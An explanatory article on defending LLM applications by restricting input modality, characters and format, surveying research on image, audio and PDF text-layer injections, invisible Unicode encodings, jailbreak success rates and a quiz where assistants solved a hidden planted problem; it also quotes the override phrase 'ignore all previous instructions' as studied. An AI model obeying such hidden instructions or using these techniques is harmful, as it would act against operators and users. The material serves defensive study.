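# Restricting input modality and format as a defense for language model applications

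## What restricting the form of input means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a likely next piece and appending it. Companies build applications on such models to answer customers, summarize documents and handle email, and anyone whose words reach the model can try to steer it. An application can make this harder by restricting the form of input it accepts. It can refuse images and files, unusual characters, program code, or all but a few languages, or it can refuse free text entirely and give the user only a form to fill in. A program can apply these restrictions without working out what the sender wants.

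For example, an airline's support assistant might answer customers' questions about delays, refunds and lost bags. It can look up a booking, fetch the airline's policy pages and emails from partner hotels, and issue a voucher. Being able to type freely, perhaps in Portuguese, and attach photos would appeal both to an honest traveller with a broken suitcase and to someone trying to get a voucher that the airline does not owe.

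### One sequence of tokens

When a customer writes to the assistant, the application builds a prompt. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, then adds the earlier conversation, the new message and any documents it has fetched. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of a financial assistant, where a single context contains an instruction to be concise, a user's question about a company's cash flow and two retrieved documents on its results. A tokenizer then splits the prompt into short pieces called tokens, each with its own number, and the model receives one long sequence of numbers.

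The application uses special tokens to mark where the operator's text, the user's text, the model's own reasoning and tool output begin and end. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, and to use a fetched web page as information without following any instructions in it. But these markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and whether the model handles each source as intended depends on its training.

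*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives evidence that models learn role labels badly. The researchers trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role the model assigns to each token. They used the same passages of ordinary web text inside every kind of label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then put a whole conversation about gardening inside user labels. The classifiers gave passages that were originally the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text, because the style of the passages overrode the label. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

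Some researchers want to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes that the application label each token as instruction or data, and that the model apply a fixed rotation to the vectors representing data tokens. The two kinds of token would then differ from the first layer onward, and an attacker who controls only the wording could not change which tokens are rotated. The later layers would still have to learn to treat the two kinds differently.

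### Prompt injection and jailbreak

Untrusted text is any text an attacker may have written, whether a user typed it or the application fetched it. Prompt injection is untrusted text that makes a model depart from the task its operator or user set. The attacker is the user in direct prompt injection, while in indirect prompt injection a third party plants the text somewhere the application will fetch it, and the user is often the victim. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the model in a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it. At the airline, a hotel's email could contain a similar hidden instruction.

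A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training should refuse, such as help with a weapon. It can target a model directly, without an application or an operator's instructions. The developer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, has long complained that people confuse it with jailbreaking (e.g. Willison (2024)). His definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted strings. An earlier NIST report classified jailbreaks as prompt injection, and Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification. NIST's 2025 edition uses a wider heading, direct prompting attacks, that covers both.

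The disagreement matters to anyone choosing a restriction because jailbreaks and prompt injections cause different harms. For example, a jailbroken airline assistant writes something that would embarrass the airline, while one attacked through prompt injection issues unauthorized vouchers or reveals another passenger's itinerary.

Practitioners worry most about injection. Prompt injection came first for the third time running in the ranking of LLM application risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published in August 2026 (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). It would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because teams work so hard to prevent injection that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the ranking then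 measures effort and concern, and the actual harm is still largely uncounted.

### Form and meaning

An input check is the program or small model that decides whether an input may reach the main model. It can check the input's form, such as how long the string is, which characters it contains, or whether it is a valid date. It can also check meaning, such as whether a customer is trying to get a refund under false pretences. A few lines of ordinary code can do most checks of form, and they give the same result every time, however persuasively the input is worded. Checking meaning requires something that interprets language, usually another model. NIST warns that such detectors are themselves vulnerable to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard.

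The distinction between form and meaning is not always clear. For example, whether an input is English prose seems to be a question of form, but no short rule can answer it, so checking requires statistics or a trained classifier.

Separately, developers can choose between a blocklist, which rejects only the forms it lists, and an allowlist, which accepts only the forms it lists. The usual blocklist for prompt injection looks for known phrases, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises developers to be wary of this approach because an attacker can express the same meaning in endless ways.

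An allowlist avoids this problem by defining acceptable input instead of attacks. Its errors are false rejections, in which the check refuses legitimate input. For example, a rule that admits only unaccented letters rejects the name of a passenger called Zoë. Commercial guidance already recommends allowlists despite these errors. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* tells developers to check user data against a list of acceptable characters or words and a maximum length before adding it to a prompt, and to leave out whatever fails.

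An application can restrict the form of its input in four ways. It can limit the modality, which is whether the input is text, image, audio, video or a file. Within text, it can limit the characters, or the language and genre, where genre separates ordinary prose from program code or ciphertext. The strictest option is to require a schema, a fixed description of the fields an input must have and the values each may take. One common field type is the enum, whose value must come from a short, predefined list.

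| Restriction | A rule the airline might adopt | What it is mainly meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Text only, no photos, voice messages or PDFs | Injections and jailbreaks carried by pictures, sound or files |
| Characters | Letters, digits and common punctuation | Injections in invisible characters, jailbreaks in disguised spelling |
| Language and genre | Prose in English or Spanish | Mostly jailbreaks that use encodings, code or less common languages |
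| Schema | A topic from a list, a booking reference and a date | Mostly prompt injection, though it leaves little room for a jailbreak |

How much the first three rows achieve against jailbreaks depends on why a given jailbreak works. NIST gives two reasons that handwritten jailbreaks work. Some exploit mismatched generalization, where the model understands a form of text that its safety training never covered, such as an encoding, a cipher, symbols in place of letters or a less common language. Restrictions on form are well suited to blocking these, apart from a few variants such as swapping a word for its synonym. Other jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. They create a conflict between the model's tendency to follow instructions and its safety rules, for example by asking it to play a character or forbidding it to refuse. These requests use ordinary sentences and characters, so a check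 for plain English prose will pass them, as it will an injection written in good English. Of the four restrictions, only the schema can block such attacks, because it leaves the attacker nowhere to write a sentence.

### Language-theoretic security

Defending software by narrowing its input is an older idea than language models. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set out the theory in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* in December 2011, with network protocols and file formats in mind. The approach is called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In their account, an exploit is in effect a program that the attacker writes as crafted input and the target's own input-handling code runs. Sergey Bratus, one of the researchers, told Dark Reading that the computational power of such code ends up "making any input a program".

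In the LANGSEC approach, the designer first describes all valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings, and then writes a recognizer, a program that decides whether a given string belongs to the set. The recognizer must finish before any other code processes the input. Most software instead scatters its checks among the processing steps, a pattern the LANGSEC project's website calls a "shotgun parser".

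The language should also be as simple as the job allows. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognize them. Regular languages, such as a date format, are the simplest and need only a machine with a fixed, finite memory. Context-free languages allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets, and need a machine with a stack. The languages at the top need a general-purpose computer, and whether an input is valid can be undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. Sassaman and colleagues treat computing power as a privilege that, like any other, should be granted to an input sparingly.

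A simple input format also makes it easier for two components to interpret the same input identically. If they interpret it differently, an attacker can write input that the checking component reads one way and the component it protects reads another. The 2011 article describes a website certificate with several names in its name field. One program returned only the first name, another accepted the certificate for two banks listed after it, and a third accepted it for any site. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) traces input-handling bugs to checks that are too weak for what the program assumes about its input and to components that disagree about what the input is.

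The theory works as its founders intended for the airline's date field. The valid strings form a regular language, so a short recognizer can decide whether an input is valid before the application builds the prompt.

With free text, the airline wants to admit honest questions from customers, but nobody can write a grammar that separates them from dishonest ones. The model doesn't reject anything itself, because it can continue any string of characters. Making the input language easy to recognize doesn't help either. The set of all strings of up to 500 printable characters is a regular language that one line of code can recognize perfectly, but it contains many injections. A simple language was safe in a network stack because the danger there was in parsing, whereas the danger in a language model is in how it reacts to text that any parser would accept. Components also can't be made to agree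 on what an input means, because there is no specification of how a model interprets a sentence for a check to match.

In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono apply the theory mainly to the model's output. They examine structured outputs, where a model must answer in a fixed data format, and tool calls, where its output triggers an action in other software. Both have grammars, and both are common. A company that routes LLM traffic told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tool calls. Von Hippel and Miyazono knew of only one earlier study of LLMs from a LangSec perspective. LangSec can be applied to a model's input where the designer is willing to replace free text with something that has a grammar.

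### The comparison with SQL

Programs query databases in SQL, which once had a very similar problem. A carelessly written application pastes a visitor's text into the middle of a query. If the text contains SQL, the database executes it, and the visitor can use a search box to read or erase records. Developers tried to filter out dangerous patterns with regular expressions, but Sassaman and colleagues point out that this could not work in general, because SQL is not a regular language.

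Parameterized queries did work. The program first sends the database a query with a gap in it, such as "find the booking whose reference is ___". The database parses this query, which fixes the command. The program then supplies the value for the gap, and by then the database treats it as data, whatever characters it contains.

NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection because in both, an application sends data and instructions through the same channel. David C agrees that they are similar but considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same fix to work. A database executes commands and stores or compares data, whereas inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Although a prompt template with a gap for the customer's message looks like a parameterized query, the application fills the gap before the model processes anything. The model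 has no earlier stage at which to determine what the command is. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own. Developers can reduce this risk but may never eliminate it, so an LLM may be unsuitable for a task if the organization cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The NCSC and NIST agree on the cause but differ on the cure, where the evidence so far favours the NCSC. Ye and colleagues found that style overrides the labels that are supposed to serve the same purpose as parameterization. An architecture like ASIDE might change that one day.

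David C also concludes that protections should concentrate on fixed, non-LLM safeguards that limit what the system can do, and not just on keeping malicious content away from the model. Coker reports the same advice from OWASP, which wants designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. A strict schema is itself a fixed, non-LLM safeguard, so this advice allows for using one but not for relying on it alone. A schema also protects differently from a parameterized query. With a parameterized query, the database can hold any text safely because it handles the text only as data. A model does not separate data from instructions in this way, so a date field is safer than a message box only to the extent that an attacker can do less with a date.

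### Counting an attacker's choices

If a check accepts N different inputs, choosing one of them conveys log₂ N bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. A date within a given year is one of 365 values, so it carries about 8.5 bits. There are 95 printable ASCII characters (those on a basic English keyboard, including the space), so each carries about 6.57 bits, and a 500-character message carries about 3,285 bits.

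| What the airline accepts | Possible inputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A topic from a list of 8 | 8 | 3 |
| A date within a year | 365 | 8.5 |
| A flight number from 1 to 9999 | 9,999 | 13.3 |
| A booking reference of six letters or digits | about 2.2 billion | 31.0 |
| All four fields together | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | 55.8 |
| 500 printable ASCII characters | 95⁵⁰⁰ | 3,285 |
| An uncompressed color photo of a million pixels | 2²⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 24 million |

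The whole four-field form gives an attacker about as much choice as eight or nine typed characters. The airline can test the date field completely by running its assistant on all 365 values, several times each since the output may vary, and checking every result. No test suite could cover more than a tiny fraction of the 95⁵⁰⁰ possible 500-character strings. Requiring readable prose would not make full testing feasible either. Even if only one string in 2²⁵⁰⁰ passed for English, the attacker would still have 785 bits of choice.

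The count is an upper limit on how much inputs can vary, but variety is only part of what makes an input dangerous. A yes-or-no field carries a single bit, yet that bit can trigger a refund. A customer can also enter a false travel date that fits the schema and claim compensation they aren't owed, which the airline can catch by looking up the booking.

The number of bits an input can carry also doesn't predict how often an attack succeeds. Ye and colleagues had one model reword injected passages that imitated another model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached their goal, fell from 61% to 10%. A character count would not have predicted that drop. Bits are a more reliable measure when an input has very few possible values, because a choice among 365 dates leaves no style to imitate.

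Repeated submissions also add up. Someone who submits the date field 386 times has chosen as many bits as a 500-character message holds, although every submission is still a date. The airline leaves a larger gap if it counts only what the customer enters. If the assistant also fetches a 20,000-character email from a hotel, about 131,000 bits of untrusted text reach the model, however short the customer's form is.

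## Accepting text but not images, audio or files

The simplest way to block a modality is to give the application no way to pass it to the model. If an airline's application sends the model only a text string, customers cannot submit a photo, even if the model can read images. The restriction must also cover content the application fetches itself. An assistant with no upload button can still receive images if it opens the attachments to a hotel's emails.

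Accepting only text prevents three kinds of attack: instructions written in images, small changes to pixels or sound that an attacker computes to steer the model, and text hidden in documents. The restriction helps the airline most when an attacker could not get the same result by typing.

### Instructions written inside pictures

A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can usually read the words in a picture and sometimes obeys them. A filter that examines only the typed message misses those words. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) cites earlier work in which harmful requests drawn as pictures succeeded 82.5% of the time against open models.

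Their own experiment gives a less alarming result. They sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts to four models, both as typed text and as images of black letters on a white background, in twelve font sizes. They switched off the hosting service's filters for the three commercial models.

| Model | Success as typed text | Success as a picture, at the best font size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
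| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Prompts in pictures worked no better than typed prompts against any of the four models, so banning pictures would not have stopped someone who could type the same prompt. This may not hold for every newer model. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of delivering misleading content rather than jailbreaks. On one benchmark, typed text worked best against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 47%, while words in the picture worked best against Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 57%.

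A ban on images helps more against indirect injection, where the person typing is not the attacker. For example, a traveller might forward a photo of a hotel notice without seeing an instruction to the assistant in the small print. The model must be able to read the text for the attack to work. In the test by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the success rate was lowest at a font size of 6 pixels and levelled off at 10 to 12.

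### Small changes to pixels and sound

An attacker with a copy of a model can compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each input number to make a chosen output more likely. The attacker moves every pixel slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats this hundreds of times. Suppose the gradient at color value i is gᵢ and no value may move by more than ε. One step can then raise the score for the chosen output by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Each term is tiny, but a million-pixel photo has three million color values, so the total can be large.

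An attacker cannot change text in small steps, because tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and there is no token halfway between "refund" and "voucher". The gradient usually points to a place where there is no token, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the result, and anyone who looks at the message can see the swaps. Pixel values are also whole numbers, but their 256 levels are so close together that rounding to the nearest one does little to weaken the attack.

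An attacker has far more room to vary an image than a short text message. Shifting each color value by up to 16 levels in either direction gives 33 options per value, or about 5 bits. That adds up to roughly 15 million bits in a photo that still looks ordinary, compared with 3,285 bits in a 500-character message.

Text-only input makes optimizing an attack harder and more visible, but doesn't rule it out. Of the 1,000 prompts in *Reading Between the Pixels*, 229 came from GCG, a method that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. These succeeded against GPT-4o 76% of the time as typed text, but only 5% as images.

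Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, attacked closed models by changing the pixels of images. Without access to the models' internals, they optimized each picture against three open image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers, and relied on the effect carrying over to the closed models. They combined a very faint overlay of the attacker's sentence with computed noise, keeping every pixel change within 16 levels. They then asked each model to caption 100 altered photos. The reported success rates for producing the attacker's sentence were 74% on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5.

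Those captioning figures are generous, because any output that a judge model scored above 0.3 for similarity to the target counted as a success. The average score on GPT-4o implies that successful attacks on it averaged at most about 0.46. A second task gives firmer evidence. The researchers tried to force one short wrong answer to 100 different questions and succeeded 82%, 58%, 79% and 2% of the time on the same four models, with similarity scores that imply near-exact matches. All four models now have successors, and the gap between Claude and the others suggests that the attack's success depends heavily on how a developer builds and trains the model.

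Sound gives an attacker similar freedom. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings that a user might ask an assistant to transcribe or identify, shaping the changes to resemble room echo. They optimized each 15-second clip on 100 user instructions, then tested it on 100 new ones. Across 13 open models, average success rates for different kinds of misbehavior ranged from 79% to 96%. They also got three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral to make unauthorized tool calls in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. The attack required the weights of the target model or a closely related one.

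One open model, SpeechGPT, resisted much better, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, while the other token-based models they compare it with have more than 16,300. That fits the idea that attackers need room to optimize, but SpeechGPT is only one model and may differ in other ways. Their test of clip length is more convincing because it kept the model fixed. Attack success rose as clips got longer and the attacker had more sound to alter.

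Adding a warning about injections to the model's prompt lowered the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehavior. Asking the model to review its own answer caught only 28% of attacks. A detector that measured how much attention the model paid to the recording, compared with the user's request, caught 93%. That fell to 69% when the attacker made the attack draw less of the model's attention to avoid detection. Switching off audio input removes this route of attack.

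### The same models with text alone

The evidence is mixed on whether switching off a model's extra modalities makes it safer from jailbreaks. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) tests a story-based jailbreak as text and as narrated audio. On one set of harmful requests, audio raised the success rate from 44% to 58% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 86% to 89% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but lowered it from 99% to 85% on Qwen2.5-Omni. In *RedVox* (2026), models were most vulnerable to spoken requests, giving harmful responses to 10% to 44% of them, and open models were broadly safer on text. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but often protected secrets such as account numbers less well in speech.

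Even a blank image can change how readily a model refuses requests. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests to 17 open models, with and without a plain white image. Some models have an optional reasoning mode, so there were 22 settings in all. They measured each setting's refusal threshold (how readily it refuses overall) separately from how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7.

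| Model | Requests | Refused, text only | Refused, with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (VLGuard "Clean" version) | Harmful | 61.8% | 29.3% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | Harmful | 93.9% | 69.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | Harmful | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Harmless | 40.0% | 74.1% |

Banning images would make the first two models in the table safer, but Kimi-VL would answer more harmful requests. Qwen3-VL-2B would refuse fewer harmless requests.

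*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request, after finding that adding an image barely changed how often five of ten models refused directly harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect. Their case is stronger because they chose harmless requests that sound risky. Without an image, the models refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of these, depending on the setting, so an image had room to raise or lower the rate. Both studies used open models, so an airline using a commercial model would have to test that model with the kinds of input it plans to accept.

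### Converting everything to text

Many applications want the information in a photo or a voice message without the risk, so they convert it to text first. With a customer's photo of a receipt, this works as follows:

1. An optical character recognition (OCR) program finds the letters in the photo and outputs them as a string.
2. The application discards the photo.
3. The input check examines the string.
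4. The model receives the string and never processes a pixel.

Pixel changes computed to steer the model's image encoder have no effect, because the encoder never runs. An attacker could instead target the OCR program, or the transcription program for speech. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) lists transcription errors among what attackers exploit. But even a successful attack on either program produces only text, which a person or another program can inspect.

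Conversion to text preserves any readable instruction. If the receipt contains an instruction to issue a voucher, OCR will copy it into the prompt, and the model may be more likely to obey it as text than as an image. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, planted the same commands in 191 documents and gave each document to six models, both as text and as page images. The commands included appending a marker to the answer and replacing the answer with a fixed phrase.

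| Model | Append, text | Append, page image | Replace, text | Replace, page image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 5.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 47.3% | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The models could often transcribe commands in the images that they did not follow, so an inability to read the text does not explain the difference. Qwen also followed commands far more often in OCR transcripts of the pages than in images of the same pages, so for this model, converting images to text reverses much of the drop in compliance.

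Some researchers therefore suggest the opposite conversion, in which the application turns untrusted text into page images before the model reads it, but this defense is fragile. Liu and colleagues found that larger type and higher resolution each raised Qwen's rate of obeying replacement commands by more than 25 points. For Qwen and Gemini, an attacker who could try eight wordings largely closed the gap between images and text on appending and formatting commands. The conversion also hurt Qwen's performance on questions that required combining two passages, where it scored only 62% as high with page images as with text.

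Converting inputs to text also loses information. Transcription discards tone of voice and adds a delay, and OCR gets nothing from a photo of a broken suitcase. The airline could ask a vision model to describe the suitcase and pass on only the description, but a model would then be processing the image again. In the captioning test by Ding and colleagues, the attacker's sentence appeared in this kind of description.

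### A PDF's page and its text layer

A PDF has two versions of its contents. A viewer displays a page by following instructions that draw shapes at given positions. A program extracts text by looking up the characters for those shapes in separate tables in the file, which support searching, copying and screen readers. The PDF standard does not require the displayed and extracted text to match.

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make them differ, in four families:

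- The file can declare that the visible letters stand for other letters, so a page that displays "SAFE" yields "FRAUD".
- It can contain text that the viewer never paints, or paints where no one can see it.
- It can store the words in a different order from the one a reader would follow, which can attach an answer to the wrong question.
- It can leave out font information, so that extraction programs have to guess at the letters and guess differently.

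Only the second family requires hidden text, so a filter that looks for hidden text will miss the others.

They ran test files for all 25 techniques through 16 PDF programs. Adobe Acrobat extracted something different from the visible page for 9 techniques, the fewest of any program, and PDFium did so for 22. They then asked seven commercial AI services to summarize documents or answer questions about them. Between 12 and 21 of the techniques changed the answers, depending on the service, and most of these worked in at least eight of ten attempts. The false content never appeared in 1,260 control runs without the manipulation. The planted text was false claims, not commands, so these figures measure how often planted content reaches the model, not how often models follow planted commands.

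The software that prepares the file seems to matter more than the model. Three Anthropic models of very different ability were vulnerable to the same 15 techniques. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's interface but 17 through Microsoft's cloud. An application that accepts PDFs therefore depends on an extraction program that its developers may never have chosen or tested.

### The quiz with a sixth problem

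*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 with two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page. Each had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second also had several additions in its text layer. One was a sixth problem, which asked for the solutions of t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Others told any AI solver to identify itself and to carry out a request involving a cryptographic signature.

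Howard gave each version to two assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the five problems and the challenge on the ordinary quiz. On the altered quiz, they also solved the sixth problem, correctly answering t = 3 or t = 8.

Both assistants noticed the mismatch. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and included it "for completeness". Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes directed at AI as content, not instructions, but still solved the hidden problem. Both ignored the signing request, and neither visibly answered the question about its identity.

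Howard ran each combination once and did not control how the assistants processed the file, so the result does not establish a failure rate. It does show a weakness in looking only for suspicious commands, because the sixth problem contained nothing malicious and looked just like the work the user had asked for. In the airline's case, a hotel invoice might have an extra night's stay in its text layer, which the assistant would add to the refund.

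### Extracting text or reading the page

An application can avoid the text layer by drawing each page as a viewer would (rendering it) and reading the resulting picture with OCR or a vision model. This would have removed the hidden quiz problem, but reading the rendered page and reading the text layer let in different content.

| Content of the PDF | Extract the text layer | Render, then use OCR | Render, then use a vision model |
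|---|---|---|---|
| Text that the page does not show | Usually gets in | Stays out | Stays out |
| Letters that extract as other letters | False version gets in | Visible version gets in | Visible version gets in |
| A readable printed instruction | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
| Words inside a scan or photo | Stay out | Get in | Get in |
| Tiny or faint print | Gets in | Depends on size and contrast | Depends on size and contrast |
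| Pixel changes that steer a model | Stay out | Can only corrupt the transcript | Get in |

Text extraction can also let in invisible Unicode characters, which a character filter can remove. Even with rendering, the machine may read text that a person would not notice. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, halving the contrast of the images barely changed how often the attacks worked.

The airline's check and its model also need to examine the same version of a document, or they may interpret it differently. A check that reads only the text layer misses an instruction in a scanned image, while a check that reads only the rendered page misses hidden text that the model may still receive. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that extraction also destroys evidence, because a plain string doesn't show that its text was white on a white page. They built a detector that examines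 the file's structure along with its text, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.96 (where 1 is perfect) on their generated PDFs. But a detector using text alone scored perfectly before failing their checks for shortcuts, so high scores on this benchmark may not carry over to real documents.

Liu and Ming consider rendering the strongest defense against mismatches between the page and the text layer, provided the application always uses it. None of their 25 techniques worked on Gemini's web chat with documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked, apparently because the service had switched to text extraction. It did not notify the user of the change. Processing time is a likely reason for such a switch. On academic papers, rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per file, whereas their scanner for suspicious structures took less than 0.3 seconds. However, the scanner flagged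 the fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 published papers, so an application that rejected every flagged file would turn away legitimate papers.

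## Limiting the characters that text may contain

Even plain text can contain characters that people can't see. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. A capital R, for example, is U+0052, where the digits after the plus sign are in base 16. Computers display text by looking up each code point's shape in a font, and some code points have no visible shape. A tokenizer turns all the code points into tokens, including the invisible ones, so a model can receive words that nobody reading the same message would notice.

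### Look-alike and invisible characters

Some characters are easy to mistake for others. The Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) looks the same as the Latin a (U+0061) in most fonts. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives two examples, "paypal" with each a replaced by a Cyrillic letter and "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic. A filter that searches for the Latin spelling misses both.

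Zero-width characters take up no room. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks where a line may break in scripts such as Thai and Khmer, which don't put visible spaces between words. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) stops neighboring letters from joining, and the zero-width joiner (U+200D) joins them.

Text can be written in binary with two invisible characters, one for 0 and the other for 1. In an eight-digit code, R is 01010010. "Reply VIOLET" has 12 characters, counting the space, so it becomes 96 invisible characters, which fit between two words of an ordinary question.

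The Unicode tag block (U+E0000 to U+E007F) is more compact. It has an invisible counterpart for every printable ASCII character, so the same message takes only 12 characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that these characters were meant for labelling the language of a text. The Consortium dropped that use, then restored 96 of the 97 characters for emoji. The flag of Wales, for instance, is a black flag followed by invisible tags that spell "gbwls" and a closing tag. Tags are designed to express "never textual content itself", but a model has no built-in rule against reading them as text.

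Variation selectors are also invisible. They determine which version of the preceding character appears, such as a colored or a black-and-white emoji, and an attacker can attach a long string of them to a single emoji. Bidirectional controls, which people sometimes need when writing languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, change the order in which characters appear on a screen.

### Whether models obey hidden text

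*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models act on invisible instructions. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give an answer other than the correct one, written in either zero-width binary or tags. Depending on the run, the system prompt gave no hint, a hint that certain code points contained an instruction, or the full rules for decoding them. Five models answered with and without a tool for running Python code, producing 8,308 outputs in all. Graves counted a model as complying only if its output contained the answer the hidden instruction asked for and not the correct one.

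| Model | Complied, no code tool | Complied, with code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool makes such a difference because decoding is hard for a model to do by recognizing patterns but takes only a few lines of code. Answers that complied usually included this code.

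These rates average four conditions, three of which included a hint. Without a hint, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time without the tool, and models with the tool complied 0% to 11% of the time. Graves therefore treats the high rates as a measure of what models can decode when told to, and the low rates as what an attacker who controls only a document could expect. A hotel that emails the airline can hide text in its email but can't write the airline's system prompt. The risk is higher in applications that copy descriptions of third-party tools into the prompt, because an attacker could put the decoding rules in a description.

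The unhinted rates are low but not zero. At a success rate of 11%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 69% of the time. Graves also cites a 2024 demonstration in which Johann Rehberger used tag characters against Microsoft Copilot to extract personal data through hidden links. The figures without the code tool are less relevant today because all five models in the study have successors and agents now normally have such a tool.

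With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions encoded in zero-width binary and almost none of those encoded in tags. Opus followed all the instructions encoded in tags and 48% to 68% of those in zero-width binary. A filter that covers only one of the two codes would therefore protect some models and not others.

Graves also tried opening the hidden text with an order to ignore all previous instructions. Compared with milder wording, this lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet. The comparison is uneven because these orders always came with full decoding rules, while the milder wording often came with weaker hints or none. The fuller rules could explain Sonnet's rise. They also make the drops for Opus and GPT-5.2 more impressive, and suggest that these two models had learned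 to resist the phrase even after decoding it themselves.

### Cleaning text before checking it

An application can remove most of these characters before the text reaches either the input check or the model. The steps run in this order:

1. Normalize the text, which means rewriting different spellings of the same text into one standard form.
2. Delete characters of any kind the application doesn't accept, or reject the whole input if it contains them.
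3. Compare the cleaned text with the raw text. A 30-character question with "Reply VIOLET" hidden in it in binary is 126 code points long, and a gap that size has no innocent explanation in English.
4. Log what was removed by its code point numbers, since a log of the characters themselves would look empty.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms. NFC and NFD merge only spellings that should look and behave the same. NFC represents an accented letter as one code point, while NFD represents it as a letter followed by a separate accent. NFKC and NFKD also merge characters that differ in appearance, such as superscript and ordinary digits.

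| Original | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| C followed by a separate cedilla | Ç | Ç |
| The ohm sign | Greek omega | Greek omega |
| Full-width letters, as in some East Asian text | Unchanged | Ordinary letters |
| ½ | Unchanged | 1⁄2 |
| Cyrillic а | Unchanged | Unchanged |
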